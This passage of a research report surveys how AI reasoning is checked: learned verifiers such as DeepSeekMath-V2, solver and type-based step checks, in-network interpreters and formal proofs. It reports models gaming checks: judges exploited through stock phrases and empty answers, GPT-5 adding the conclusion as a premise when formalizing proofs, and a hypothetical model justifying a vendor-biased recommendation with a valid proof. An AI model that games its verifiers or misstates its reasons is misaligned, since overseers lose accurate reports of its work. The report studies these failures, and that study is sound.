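DeepSeek combined several of these ideas in DeepSeekMath-V2, a model for writing proofs in ordinary mathematical prose (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025). The team started from the observation that a model asked to write and assess a proof in the same response tended to declare the proof correct, even when a separate verifier easily found flaws.

Training began with the verifier. Mathematicians scored each proof 1 if it was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it was sound but had minor errors or gaps, and 0 if it was fatally flawed. The verifier had to list the problems in a proof and score it, and its reward was higher the closer its score was to the mathematicians' score.

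The verifier could still earn its reward by giving a bad proof the right low score while citing problems that didn't exist. So the team trained a second checker, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the reported problems exist and justify the score. Adding its verdict to the reward raised the average quality of the verifier's analyses from 0.85 to 0.96, as rated by the meta-verifier itself. The accuracy of the verifier's scores stayed the same.

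The model that writes the proofs then learned to grade them. For each problem it produces a proof and a self-assessment, and its reward is

R = 0.76 × (proof score) + 0.24 × (accuracy of self-score) × (quality of self-assessment)

provided that the output follows the required format. The accuracy of the self-score is 1 minus its distance from the verifier's score. Suppose the written assessment is of perfect quality whenever the self-score is accurate. A flawed proof that scores 0 earns 0.24 if the model admits that it is flawed, and nothing if the model gives it full marks. A perfect proof with an accurate self-score earns 1. Honesty about a failure pays, but much less than finding and fixing the error before submitting the proof.

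For the hardest problems, the system started with 64 proofs and ran 64 checks on each. It paired the best proofs with analyses that reported problems, then rewrote the proofs, for up to 16 rounds or until one passed all 64 checks. Human experts then graded the results. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90.

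The expert grades matter because much of the rest of the system is circular. As the prover improved, its errors became harder to find, and the team needed new labels to keep the verifier up to date. It produced them by running the verifier many times on each proof and having the meta-verifier check any problems reported. This process replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training. In spot checks, the automated labels agreed well with expert judgement, but if the verifier and the meta-verifier both missed an error, the flawed proof would be labelled correct in the training data.

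Kong and colleagues built on the same design in July 2026. Their verifier also learns from a second checker's verdict on its reasons. Most of their expert-labelled proofs were bad, which could have taught the verifier to reject everything. To prevent this, they had models repair some of the flawed proofs and added about 1,200 of the repaired versions as good examples. The finished system accepts a proof only if eight separate passes all accept it.

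### What a check adds

Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of right solutions and 20% of wrong ones. Given 100 solutions, half of them right, it accepts 45 right ones and 10 wrong ones. An accepted solution picked at random then has a 45/55 chance, or about 82%, of being right, up from 50% without the verifier.

If a second check has the same error rates as the first but makes independent mistakes, it accepts about 40.5 of the 45 correct solutions that the first check accepted and 2 of the 10 incorrect ones. The chance that an accepted solution is correct rises to 95%. If the second check repeats the first one's errors, it accepts the same 55 solutions and the chance doesn't change.

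Real checks usually fall in between. Suppose five of the ten wrong solutions that got through contain a mistake that this verifier never detects. If the same verifier runs again, those five pass, along with perhaps one of the others. A solution that passes both runs then has about an 87% chance of being right. A third or fourth run would barely change that, because the five would keep passing while each run rejected a few more right solutions.

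If a verifier accepts 90% of correct solutions on each pass, a rule that requires all eight independent passes to accept would keep only 0.9⁸, or 43%, of them. The rule Kong and colleagues use therefore works best with a verifier that seldom rejects correct proofs.

They also measured how well general-purpose models check proofs, using 888 proofs that experts had judged. The last column below repeats the 100-solution calculation with their figures, assuming half the proofs are valid.

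| Model | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Chance that an accepted proof is valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 61% |

Approval from the most lenient of these models is weak evidence that a proof is valid. Some of the correct rejections also missed the actual flaw. When Kong and colleagues required the model to identify it, GPT-5.5's success rate on invalid proofs fell from 73.3% to 55.1%. The team had chosen difficult proofs, on which an earlier verifier gave inconsistent verdicts, and newer models may well do better.

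When the same model writes and checks an answer, the checker is more likely to share the writer's errors. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested this on questions about medical images. Six models judged their own and one another's wrong answers without knowing which model had written them. Each was more likely to accept a wrong answer if it was its own, even after adjusting for how readily each model accepted answers in general and how convincing each model's errors were to all the judges. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), which uses difficult mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at rejecting errors in its own solutions. Claude Sonnet 4 labelled almost everything correct, whoever had written it.

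Switching to a different checker doesn't remove the problem, because stronger models make subtler mistakes. *Variation in Verification* (2025) paired 15 verifiers with 15 solution writers and found that weak writers' errors were easier to catch, since they often contradicted themselves. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) kept the verifier fixed and improved only the model it was checking, and the verifier missed a larger share of errors. A company that saves money by having a cheap verifier check a capable model is choosing the arrangement that misses the largest share. A verifier's measured error rates also go out of date when either the verifier or the model it checks changes.

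### Wrong acceptances cost more than wrong rejections

A verifier can also check each reasoning step before the model writes the next. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical theory of verifiers that learn to do this. The verifier takes the problem and the steps so far as input, and accepts or rejects the latest step. It makes a *soundness* error if it accepts a wrong step and a *completeness* error if it rejects a correct one.

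A model that writes a correct next step only 20% of the time would have practically no chance of solving a 30-step problem on its own. With a perfect verifier and up to 40 attempts at each step, it would succeed 99.6% of the time.

If the verifier rejects half of the correct steps, the model needs about twice as many attempts but still succeeds more than 99% of the time. If the verifier instead accepts every correct step and 1% of the wrong ones, only 31% of finished 30-step solutions are right throughout. This is because four in five attempts are wrong, so about 4% of the accepted steps are wrong. Accepting wrong steps does more harm than rejecting correct ones because the model can retry a rejected step, but an accepted mistake stays in the solution and later steps build on it.

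Balcan and colleagues therefore limit the verifier to a fixed number of soundness errors and ask how few completeness errors it can make as it learns. They give an exact measure of this difficulty for any given class of verifiers. Surprisingly, for some classes, allowing one more soundness error prevents an arbitrarily large number of completeness errors, so requiring perfect soundness can lead to many more completeness errors.

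Balcan and colleagues do not assume that future traces will look like past ones. When a verifier rejects a step, the model writes something else, so the verifier's decisions change what it sees next. If a verifier has been trained only on recordings of an expert checking a model, its first mistaken rejection may lead the model to write reasoning the expert never had to judge, with a new kind of error in it. They prove that such a verifier can make far more soundness errors than one that gets corrections on traces shaped by its own decisions.

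The theory assumes that an expert could judge each step from the problem and the preceding steps, and that some verifier in the class always agrees with the expert. It doesn't require each step to bring the model closer to the answer, so a model could write thirty true statements about the jacket without ever reaching the price.

Wrong acceptances do even more harm when the verifier supplies the reward in training, because the model can learn to produce whatever the verifier accepts. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews experiments on this. In one, random errors in up to about 15% of verdicts did limited harm. In another, the judge was a language model that rewarded certain stock phrases, and training collapsed until 94% of the outputs read "Thought Process:". A third judge sometimes accepted empty answers, and the model learned to exploit this in five of ten training runs. A 5% error rate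 could therefore be harmless or ruin training, depending on whether the errors follow a pattern the model can learn.

### Looking for mistakes inside the network

All these verifiers read text. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) instead look for signs of a mistake in the computation that produced the text. They applied circuit tracing to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and, for each written step, graphed the components that influenced the result. They then trained a classifier to distinguish the graphs of correct and incorrect steps, using features such as how many components were active and how strongly.

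The classifier's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen wrong step as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing would score 50%. On artificial arithmetic, the classifier scored 92%, while the best of the simpler methods tested scored 76%. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the scores were 70% and 63%.

The GSM8K figure is too low for practical use, because catching 95% of the wrong steps would mean also flagging 80% of the right ones. The classifiers also transferred poorly. One trained on arithmetic scored 57% on GSM8K, so there seems to be no general signature of a reasoning error. A classifier trained on all the tasks together did about as well as the single-task classifiers on arithmetic and GSM8K, but on a third task, evaluating true-or-false expressions, it scored 65% against the single-task classifier's 76%. The comparison included simpler methods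 that used the model's output probabilities or internal states, but no model that read each step and judged it. An ordinary program can check every arithmetic step perfectly, and the researchers used one to label those steps.

The approach is more promising for finding out why a step went wrong. Given 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model correctly added 5 and 9, but then multiplied 14 by 7 before adding the second 7. The classifier flagged the step, and the graph showed unusually high activity in a single component associated with multiplication. When the researchers switched that component off and let the model continue, it added first and got the right answer, 147. They present this as a demonstration on individual cases, and the method takes too much computation to run routinely.

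### "Wait, let me check"

Reasoning models appear to check themselves without being asked. Their traces contain many remarks such as "Wait, is that correct?", and readers take these as signs of care.

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, studied what models write after they first reach an answer. They collected 3,427 traces from each of eight models on five sets of mathematics problems. Over 90% of the later passages kept the model's existing answer, and usually fewer than 2% replaced a wrong answer with a right one. This extra writing took up 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models did more of it on easy problems than on hard ones.

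Other studies also found that models' checks rarely lead to corrections. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026), which included checks on intermediate results, found that 85% to 95% of checks confirmed what the model had already written. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), the checks DeepSeek-R1 made after answering fixed only five failed answers, all by correcting the formatting.

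Checking should be judged by how many wrong answers it catches, since a check that confirms a correct answer hasn't failed. If a model's first answer is right 80% of the time and checking raises that to 83%, it has corrected about three of every twenty wrong answers. That is a small improvement for a step that can use up to half of the tokens, but it does fix some errors.

In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested whether models write "wait" in response to errors. They gave a model the beginning of a correct solution, or the same beginning with one arithmetic error inserted, and recorded whether "wait" appeared within the next two sentences. In OLMo-3, an open model, reinforcement learning raised the rate from 47.1% to 73.7% when the beginning contained an error, and from 19.9% to 25.4% when it did not.

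These rates can explain why most checks find nothing. If 5% of steps contain an error, then in every 100 steps, "wait" will follow 3.7 wrong steps and 24.1 right ones. About 87% of the times "wait" appears, the step before it is right, even though the word is almost three times as likely after a wrong step.

Models pick up the habit of writing "wait" mostly from training data. Kou and colleagues examined 18 models trained with reinforcement learning from a starting point where the word was virtually absent. Accuracy rose by a median of 43 percentage points, but 17 of the 18 still almost never used the word. One of them went from 11% to 91% on a standard mathematics test and wrote "wait" four times in more than two million tokens. Of 14 models trained on other models' reasoning traces, 13 began using the word. Counting "wait" is therefore a poor measure of how much a model checks its reasoning,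 and it misses checks expressed in other words.

A model can also write a correct check and then ignore it. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested for this by changing numbers in the steps before a self-check while leaving the check intact. The model sometimes used the check to recover the right answer, but in other cases it ignored the check and gave the wrong answer that followed from the altered steps.

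The researchers turned this into a score for every kind of step. First they alter the step alone and measure how much the model's confidence in its original answer changes. Then they alter all the earlier steps and measure how much difference altering the step makes in that case. The score is the average of the two changes. If altering a step moves the confidence from 95% to 94% in the first test and makes no difference in the second, its score is 0.005, and the researchers call steps at or below that level decorative. On a standard set of mathematics problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, compared with about 35% of those written by the much larger Kimi-K2.6. Most of the decorative steps were intermediate calculations, and some were self-checks. Deleting the lowest-scoring half of the steps left accuracy largely intact.

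The score can miss a step whose content appears elsewhere in the trace, because the model can get the same number from another line. It also measures confidence by making the model answer immediately, and that answer may differ from the one it would give if it kept writing. But the researchers could change whether a model used a step. They adjusted its internal state as it processed a self-check it had ignored, which made it follow the check and correct the earlier error.

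*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) trained models explicitly to judge their own solutions. They became much better at judging both their own and other models' solutions, and used far fewer tokens to solve a problem. They probably used fewer tokens because they had stopped checking automatically and now checked mainly where something looked wrong.

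## Steps executed or checked by a separate program

Most of the verifiers discussed so far are models, and a model can overlook an error for the same reason that another model made it. Code interpreters and logic solvers follow fixed rules instead. Hybrid methods combine such a program with a language model in two main ways. In some, the model writes code and an interpreter runs it to compute the answer. In others, the model writes ordinary steps, a translator turns each one into logic, and a solver tests whether it follows.

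### Programs that compute the answer

Program-aided language models, which Gao and colleagues introduced in 2022, write Python code to solve word problems, and an interpreter runs the code. In Faithful CoT, which Lyu and colleagues published in 2023, the model writes its reasoning in a symbolic form, and a solver uses it to work out the answer. In Logic-LM and LINC, also from 2023, the model similarly translates a whole logic problem into formal logic, and a solver does all the deduction.

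These methods guarantee that the answer depends on what the model wrote. If someone changes the 0.90 in the jacket program `80 * 0.75 * 0.90` to 0.80, the interpreter returns 48 instead of 54. But the guarantee covers only the step from the program to the answer. A model that found 54 in a leaked answer key could write `print(54)`, and the answer would depend on that program just as much.

Translating a whole problem at once is also fragile, because one mistranslated clue can change the answer or leave the solver with no solution. If a model translates each clue correctly 95% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it gets all ten clues of a puzzle right only about 60% of the time. Working one step at a time makes it easier to find a mistake and retry that step.

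### How a solver tests a step

A step follows from its premises if the premises cannot be true while the conclusion is false. To test this, the software uses a solver to check whether the premises and the negation of the conclusion can all be true at once. The step passes if they cannot; otherwise, the solver has found a counterexample.

*Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Alice scored higher than Bob, Charlie scored lower than Alice, and Diana scored higher than Charlie. A model concluded that Diana scored higher than Bob. To check this step, the solver receives the three premises plus the statement that Diana did not score higher than Bob. Scores of 4 for Alice, 3 for Bob, 2 for Diana and 1 for Charlie make all four statements true, so the conclusion does not follow from the premises and the step fails. The software can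 send those scores back to the model as a counterexample.

### The translation gap

The solver checks only the translation of a step, so a mistake in the translation can reverse the verdict. For example, the argument "Only members may enter. Ana is a member. So Ana may enter" is invalid, because membership is necessary for entry but not sufficient. Ana might be a member who is kept out because she owes fees. If the translation turns the rule into "All members may enter", the solver will report that the argument is valid.

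The correct translation of the rule is "if someone may enter, they are a member", but a careless translator might reverse it to "if someone is a member, they may enter". The table shows what happens when the solver adds "Ana is a member" and the negated conclusion, "Ana may not enter".

| Possible situation | With the correct rule | With the reversed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ana is a member and may enter | Excluded by the negated conclusion | Excluded by the negated conclusion |
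| Ana is a member and may not enter | Still possible | Excluded by the rule |
| Ana is not a member and may enter | Excluded by the premise about Ana | Excluded by the premise about Ana |
| Ana is not a member and may not enter | Excluded by the premise about Ana | Excluded by the premise about Ana |
| Verdict | The step fails | The step passes |

The solver makes no mistake in either column. With the reversed rule, its proof is valid, but the conclusion doesn't follow from the original sentence. The error is also easy to repeat, since a model that misread "only" when writing the step may well misread it again when translating the step.

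Contradictory premises cause a similar problem. If the premises cannot all be true before the solver adds the negated conclusion, every step passes, whatever it concludes. A careful system therefore also has to check that the premises are consistent.

Translation can also make sound steps fail. *LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on ProntoQA, a set of artificial deduction problems with statements such as "every yumpus is a zumpus". Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite answered 99% of the problems correctly, but 64% of its steps failed the checks. Some of those steps may have been invalid, but a sound step also fails if the translator never produces a version the solver can read.

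### Sending failed steps back

Hu and colleagues built a system that checks each step before the model writes the next one. The model has to list its premises, any background knowledge it needs (such as "a father is a parent") and its conclusion. GPT-4o-mini translates these into the input language of Z3, a logic solver, and judges whether the premises come from the problem and whether the background knowledge is acceptable.

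The solver's part of the score is 1 if the conclusion follows, 0 if the premises contradict it or the translation remains unreadable, and a value in between if the solver reaches neither verdict. If translated correctly, the Ana step seems to get an in-between score, because her membership neither proves that she may enter nor rules it out. If the combined score is too low, the model gets feedback and tries again. After two failed attempts, the software keeps the best one and moves on, so a finished trace can still contain steps that never passed.

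Across eight sets of problems, the share of GPT-4o-mini's solutions that had a right answer and no unverified steps rose from 21.5% to 46.6%, while its accuracy rose from 70.7% to 78.5%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the same share rose from 9.2% to 32.8%, but accuracy rose only from 55.1% to 56.8%. Part of the increase in verified solutions occurs because the system rewrites steps until they pass the same kind of check later used to grade them. On three of the eight sets, however, the share of Gemini's steps that failed the check went up.

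In a further experiment, Hu and colleagues trained Llama on about 6,000 solutions made from checked steps. Many of these solutions showed a rejected step followed by its correction. The trained model then worked without the solver. Its accuracy rose to 68.1%, but the share of its steps that failed the solver's check hardly changed, averaging about 43% compared with 42% before the training.

### Formal checks inside the trace

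Cao and colleagues trained models to write the formal check themselves. The model writes a step in ordinary language, then code that tests or calculates something. An interpreter runs the code and adds the result to the trace, and the model continues from there. A stronger model made the training examples by splitting correct solutions into parts, writing code for each part and predicting its output. The researchers then ran the code and discarded examples whose actual output differed in substance from the prediction.

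Formal checks disproved 39.3% of the steps in ordinary traces that ended in a right answer, and 52.4% in those that ended in a wrong answer. But a sound step counts as disproved if its translation is wrong, so the true share of bad steps could be lower.

The trained model with 7 billion parameters averaged 51.9% on six sets of logic, mathematics and science problems, and the one with 14 billion averaged 58.6%. Cao and colleagues report relative improvements of 10.4% and 14.2%, or 4.9 and 7.3 percentage points, over the best earlier models that reason only in ordinary language. The smaller model's lead is 2.5 points over SimpleTIR, a 7-billion-parameter model that uses code mainly to calculate and averaged 49.4%.

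SimpleTIR, which uses a program to calculate answers, did better on competition mathematics, while the model with formal checks, which uses one to test inferences, did better on logic problems. On problems from the AIME competition, SimpleTIR scored 41.0% and the model with formal checks scored 20.8%. On KOR-Bench, a set of logic problems, SimpleTIR scored 37.0% and the model with formal checks scored 51.0%.

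A more controlled comparison used the same training problems with and without the formal parts. After the first stage of training, the version with formal parts averaged 49.8% and the version without them averaged 36.3%. This gap probably overstates the benefit, because the version without formal parts did worse than the standard instruction-following release of the same model, which averaged 43.7%.

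It is also hard to attribute the gain to logical checking alone. The researchers originally required a verdict of "proved" or "disproved" after every part of a solution. Instead of calculating A + B, the models then guessed the total and used the solver to check it, and their mathematics got worse. The final version lets the model calculate when it needs a number and reserve logical checks for inferences. In the second stage of training, the reward depended on the format of the output and the final answer, so steps that passed a check added nothing to it.

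### How much a program can check

A program can recompute a sum exactly but can't easily determine whether a sentence about a family supports a conclusion. *VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides the checks between a program and a language model. It translates a trace into a small language with four kinds of step: calculations, assumptions, deductions and conclusions. The program checks that each step relies only on earlier ones, repeats the calculations and tests any rule that the translation expresses as a formula, such as "the robot never enters this square". The language model judges the rest, including every deduction.

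The translation has two stages. First, a model lists the problem's facts, assumptions and constraints without seeing the trace. Then a model that sees both the problem and the trace translates the steps. This separation makes it harder for the translator to leave out a constraint that the trace broke. But the second-stage instructions require the model to add any further assumptions that appear in the trace. If a trace includes the assumption that all members may enter, that assumption can become a premise, with only a model's judgement to prevent it.

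When Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking did all the jobs, including solving, translating and judging, its accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 83.3% to 90.0% with checking and repair, or two more of the 30 problems. Its accuracy also rose from 60.3% to 89.3% on planning routes for a simulated robot, and from 36.0% to 70.0% on CLUTRR, a test about family relationships in short stories. A simpler method, in which the model wrote and answered its own checking questions, did just as well on CLUTRR, at 70.3%.

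Zhong and colleagues also replaced the program's checks with a model's judgements and measured what difference it made.

| Task | Calculation checks done by the program | Accuracy with the program's checks | Accuracy with a model's judgements only |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 80.7% | 90.0% | 83.3% |
| Robot planning, small map | 62.3% | 98% | 99% |
| Robot planning, medium map | 66.0% | 91% | 84% |
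| Robot planning, large map | 71.2% | 82% | 77% |
| Family relationships | 2.8% | 69.4% | 67.9% |

Exact checks helped most on mathematics and the larger maps. On the family stories, the program had almost nothing to check, so most of the gain must have come from organising the trace and asking a model to judge it piece by piece. On a separate test of school mathematics, the complete verifier accepted 9.7% of wrong solutions and rejected 11.4% of correct ones. A hybrid method that includes an exact checker can therefore still have error rates like those of a good model-based verifier.

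### Consistent is not the same as proved

In *SymStep* (Usmanova, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a program tracks the state of a logic puzzle while Claude Haiku solves it. The model makes one claim at a time, such as that Alice has the cat. The program keeps a grid of the options still open to each person and rejects any claim that contradicts it. Otherwise it records the claim and fills in the consequences. If Alice has the cat, nobody else does, which may leave Bob with only one possible pet. The program fills in about 60% of the answers this way. In one version, it also points the model to the undecided item with the fewest options left.

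On 35 small puzzles from a public collection called ZebraLogicBench, Haiku solved 97% with these hints, 80% without them, and none with an ordinary chain of thought. The zero is suspicious because 18 of the puzzles involve only two houses, so guessing should solve one or two of them. The researchers traced similar zeros for Claude Sonnet on another set of puzzles to software that misread its answers, and the same may have happened here.

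In another test, Haiku tried six puzzles three times each. It succeeded in 72% of attempts when the program reported contradictions but gave no hints, and in all of them when the program gave hints but did not report contradictions. The model seldom contradicted itself. When it failed, it was usually because it repeated earlier reasoning without settling anything new. So telling the model where to look next helped more than catching errors. The hints did not help on six scheduling problems, though, where the model solved five without them and four with them.

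The grid also applies a weaker test than a solver that looks for a proof, because it checks only whether a claim can be true given what came before, not whether it must be true. "Ana may enter" passes this test even with the correct translation, because nothing in the premises rules it out. Usmanova and colleagues acknowledge that their program can accept an invented claim if it doesn't contradict anything already accepted.

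### Traces as programs that must type-check

Programming languages give values types, such as number or text, and a type checker rejects a program that tries to add a number to a name. Under the *Curry–Howard correspondence*, long known to logicians, a statement corresponds to a type, and a proof of it to a program of that type. A proof that P implies Q, for example, is a program that turns evidence for P into evidence for Q. Checking the proof then means checking that the program's types fit together.

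*Typed Chain-of-Thought* (Perrier, 2025) applies a simplified version of this idea to school mathematics. GPT-5 writes each step as one of a few operations, such as taking a number from the question, adding or multiplying. Software checks the types and units, so a step that adds dollars to a number of apples fails. It then maps how each value feeds into later ones. The software certifies a trace if enough of its steps pass and an unbroken path leads from the question to the answer. The model makes several attempts at each question, and the software takes the most common answer among the certified traces, or gives no answer if there are none.

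On 199 questions from GSM8K, the method scored 69.8%, compared with 19.6% when GPT-5 gave only an answer. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of types, because the baseline had no written steps. Comparing the traces with each other is more informative. Certified traces were right 87.2% of the time, rejected ones 40.9%, and all traces together 63.5%, so certification did pick out better solutions, but 59 of the questions had no certified trace. A stricter version raised the accuracy of certified traces to 91.6% but left 87 questions without one.

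A trace can type-check and still be wrong. The lucky jacket trace wrongly adds the two discounts, but both are percentages, so the types match. Perrier treats a well-typed trace as strong evidence of faithfulness, but in this report's terms the check concerns validity, and only the part that shows up in types, units and the connections between steps.

In *CoTs as Tractable Probabilistic Programs*, Richardson, Feng and colleagues turn a trace into a program whose steps each hold with some probability. One trace answers whether members of the band The Police could make lawful arrests. Its three steps have probabilities of 0.86, 0.96 and 0.53, which multiply to 0.4376. These probabilities measure how likely the model was to write each step, so their product is not the chance that the answer is right.

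Multiplying the steps' probabilities also penalises longer arguments. When asked whether a sea kayak would fit into a normal car, a model gave three steps for "no" and two for "yes". The steps for "no" had slightly higher probabilities on average, but "yes" scored higher overall, at about 0.85 against 0.79, because it had fewer probabilities to multiply. Richardson and colleagues are therefore developing other ways to combine the scores.

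### Running a program inside a transformer

A hybrid method normally pauses the model while an outside program runs. Some researchers instead build the interpreter into a transformer, so that the network carries out the program as it writes tokens. Giannou, Rajput and colleagues showed in *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (2023) that a looped transformer with suitable weights can do this. The input holds both the instructions and the memory, and each pass through the loop carries out part of the program.

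In March 2026, the company Percepta described a much faster version in *Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026). The team says it put an interpreter for WebAssembly, a simple machine language, into the weights of a transformer. Programmers can compile languages such as C into WebAssembly. To add 3 and 5, the transformer reads instructions to store each number, add them and output the result. It then writes a trace in which 3, 5 and 8 appear in turn. Each instruction takes at most five tokens.

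The transformer cannot overwrite what it has written, so it has to look up earlier values, much as a model following the pointer table looks back at the last number it wrote. Each lookup uses attention, which scores every earlier entry and selects the entry with the highest score. To look up entry i, attention can score each entry j as 2ij − j², which is greatest when j equals i. For example, when i is 5, entries 4, 5 and 6 score 24, 25 and 24.

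This score depends on only two numbers per entry, so the software can treat the entries as points on a plane and use a geometric shortcut to find the best one. Ordinary attention would compare the request with every earlier entry, while the shortcut takes about 20 comparisons for a trace of a million entries. Percepta's transformer writes more than 30,000 tokens a second on an ordinary processor and can run for millions of steps. It ran a Sudoku program that solved every puzzle in the tests, including a famously hard one in under three minutes.

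According to Tzamos, if the Sudoku program is correct, the transformer will run it correctly. This is a stronger guarantee than a high test score, but it doesn't close the translation gap, because a person or another model still has to turn the question into the right code. The transformer has just seven layers and represents each token with 36 numbers, so it is an interpreter, not a useful language model. Tzamos argues that running code inside the network is more transparent than calling an outside tool because every step appears in the trace, but an ordinary interpreter can also record every step.

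Later projects extended the approach. *Loom* (2026) describes a compiler that turns programs in a subset of C into instructions for a transformer. To test the transformer, the researchers ran the same instructions on an ordinary interpreter, and the results matched for every program they tried. *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) mentions two projects that built a processor into Qwen3.5-4B, an existing language model. Such a model could in principle write a program and then run it inside the same network.

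### What full formal proof can guarantee

The most demanding form of checking is a full formal proof, in which the claim and every step are written in a formal language. A proof checker accepts the proof only if every step follows the rules. Many proof checkers rely on the Curry–Howard correspondence, so they check a proof by checking the types of a program. Writing such proofs used to take experts years, but AI agents have made it much faster.

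In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic describes the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which it had published in September. Dozens of agents working under one researcher wrote the proof in 11 days. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026), Axiom Math announced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Dozens of agents directed by the company's staff completed the checked proof in 24 days and found errors, most of them minor, in the published arguments.

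Formal proof also applies to software. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic describes a project with its partner Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, sometimes after fixing bugs it had found. For comparison, verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

If the checker works correctly, an accepted proof guarantees that the formal conclusion is true whenever the formal premises are true. Readers don't need to trust the agents that wrote the proof or know how they found it. Such a proof is a *certificate*, a checked argument that a result is correct, and it need not explain how the model reached that result.

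People still have to confirm that the formal claim means what they intended. This is fairly easy for Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. A mathematician can compare that sentence with its formal version without reading the proof. The classification of finite simple groups is harder to state, because the formal version has to define several infinite families of groups and 26 exceptional ones. If one of those definitions were wrong, the checker could accept a correct proof of a different theorem.

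A claim that software has been verified can be much narrower than it sounds. In Anthropic's project, for example, one proof shows that test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a certain size, provided they run in a single thread. The proof doesn't cover larger inputs or multiple threads, and it doesn't show that the programs produce the right results. A user who reads only that the library has been "verified" might assume that the proof covers all of these things.

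A checker also does not test whether the premises are true. If the second discount on the jacket expired yesterday, the calculation that leads to 54 is still valid, but the shop will charge 60. Mathematicians usually agree on their premises in advance, but for a lawyer or a doctor, most of the work may be deciding which facts to rely on. The tests by Hu and colleagues include questions of tax law, where a solver can check whether a conclusion follows from the stated facts and rules, but not whether the taxpayer reported the facts correctly or whether a relevant rule is missing.

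Many requests have no agreed formal statement. A program can check the arithmetic in a treatment plan, but it cannot prove that the plan is right for the patient unless someone first defines "right" in formal terms. The same applies to whether a summary is fair or an email is tactful. People can formalise parts of these tasks, such as a dosage limit or a word count, but a hybrid method has to rely on the judgement of a model or a person for the rest.

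## Whether a verified trace explains the answer

A proof checker can establish that a conclusion follows from its premises. Some researchers want the same check to show how a model reached its answer. The argument for this has five steps:

1. A program can check every step of the trace.
2. The checked steps entail an answer.
3. The model gave that answer.
4. So the trace shows why the model gave it.
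5. So someone who has read the trace knows what the model will do in other cases.

Perrier equates a faithful trace with a well-typed program and defends the move from the first three claims to the fourth. Barez and colleagues connect the fourth claim to the fifth. They think people can use a justification that discloses all the relevant causes to predict a model's behaviour, but that current traces aren't good enough.

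The first three claims are about validity and the fourth is about faithfulness. The two are easy to confuse because "why 54?" can mean either "why is 54 the right price?" or "why did the model say 54?" Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish explaining how the world works from explaining how a model works in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*.

### Whether the checked steps support the answer

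Existing systems often fall short of the first three claims. Perrier got his best overall accuracy with a setting that could certify a trace when only 30% of its steps met the conditions of the rules they used, while the stricter setting required 80%. For school mathematics, Puduppully and colleagues used a checker that tests whether a step uses the right quantities but not whether it combines them with the right operation, so a trace can pass and still end in a wrong answer.

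*How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) found more encouraging results when it audited a model's correct solutions to logic problems. Training had rewarded the model only for its final answers. The model explicitly derived its answer in 96.5% of these solutions, and earlier steps entailed the answer in 89.4%. The true share may be higher, because the audit could reject sound arguments that skipped a step.

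A model that has to translate a problem into logic can make the proof easier by changing the premises. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) had GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 translate and prove 303 logic problems in Lean, a proof checker. When the models did both in one pass, they usually reported failure instead of forcing a proof. In another test, they had to translate first and then write the proof without changing the translation. GPT-5 added premises of its own in 107 of 909 runs. A judge model classified 105 of these runs, 59 of them as cases where GPT-5 had added the conclusion as a premise.

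Comparing the two stages exposes such additions but cannot catch a mistranslation in the first. On one problem, R1 noted that a certain reading of a premise would make the theorem trivial, then adopted that reading. Similarly, in *Know Your Limits* (2026), a model's translation of a contract clause about returning materials added permissions and other terms that the clause did not support.

Better checkers and closer review of translations can reduce these failures, especially in mathematics and software. But the fourth claim may be false even if the first three are true.

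### A sound proof for a choice made on other grounds

Suppose a developer asks a model for a memory-safe image-decoding library, one that cannot read or write outside the memory assigned to it. The candidates are Alder and Birch. The prompt also mentions that the developer's company has a contract with Alder's vendor. The model recommends Alder and supplies a formal proof that Alder is memory-safe, which a proof checker accepts.

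Every step of the proof is valid, and the proof shows that Alder meets the request. But suppose the model chose Alder because the prompt named Alder's vendor, and would have chosen Birch if the prompt had named Birch's. The table shows what happens if the model always chooses the option whose vendor is named and then looks for a proof.

| Memory-safe libraries | Vendor named in the prompt | Recommendation | Does a valid proof exist? |
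|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Alder's | Alder | Yes |
| Both | Birch's | Birch | Yes |
| Only Alder | Alder's | Alder | Yes |
| Only Alder | Birch's | Birch | No |

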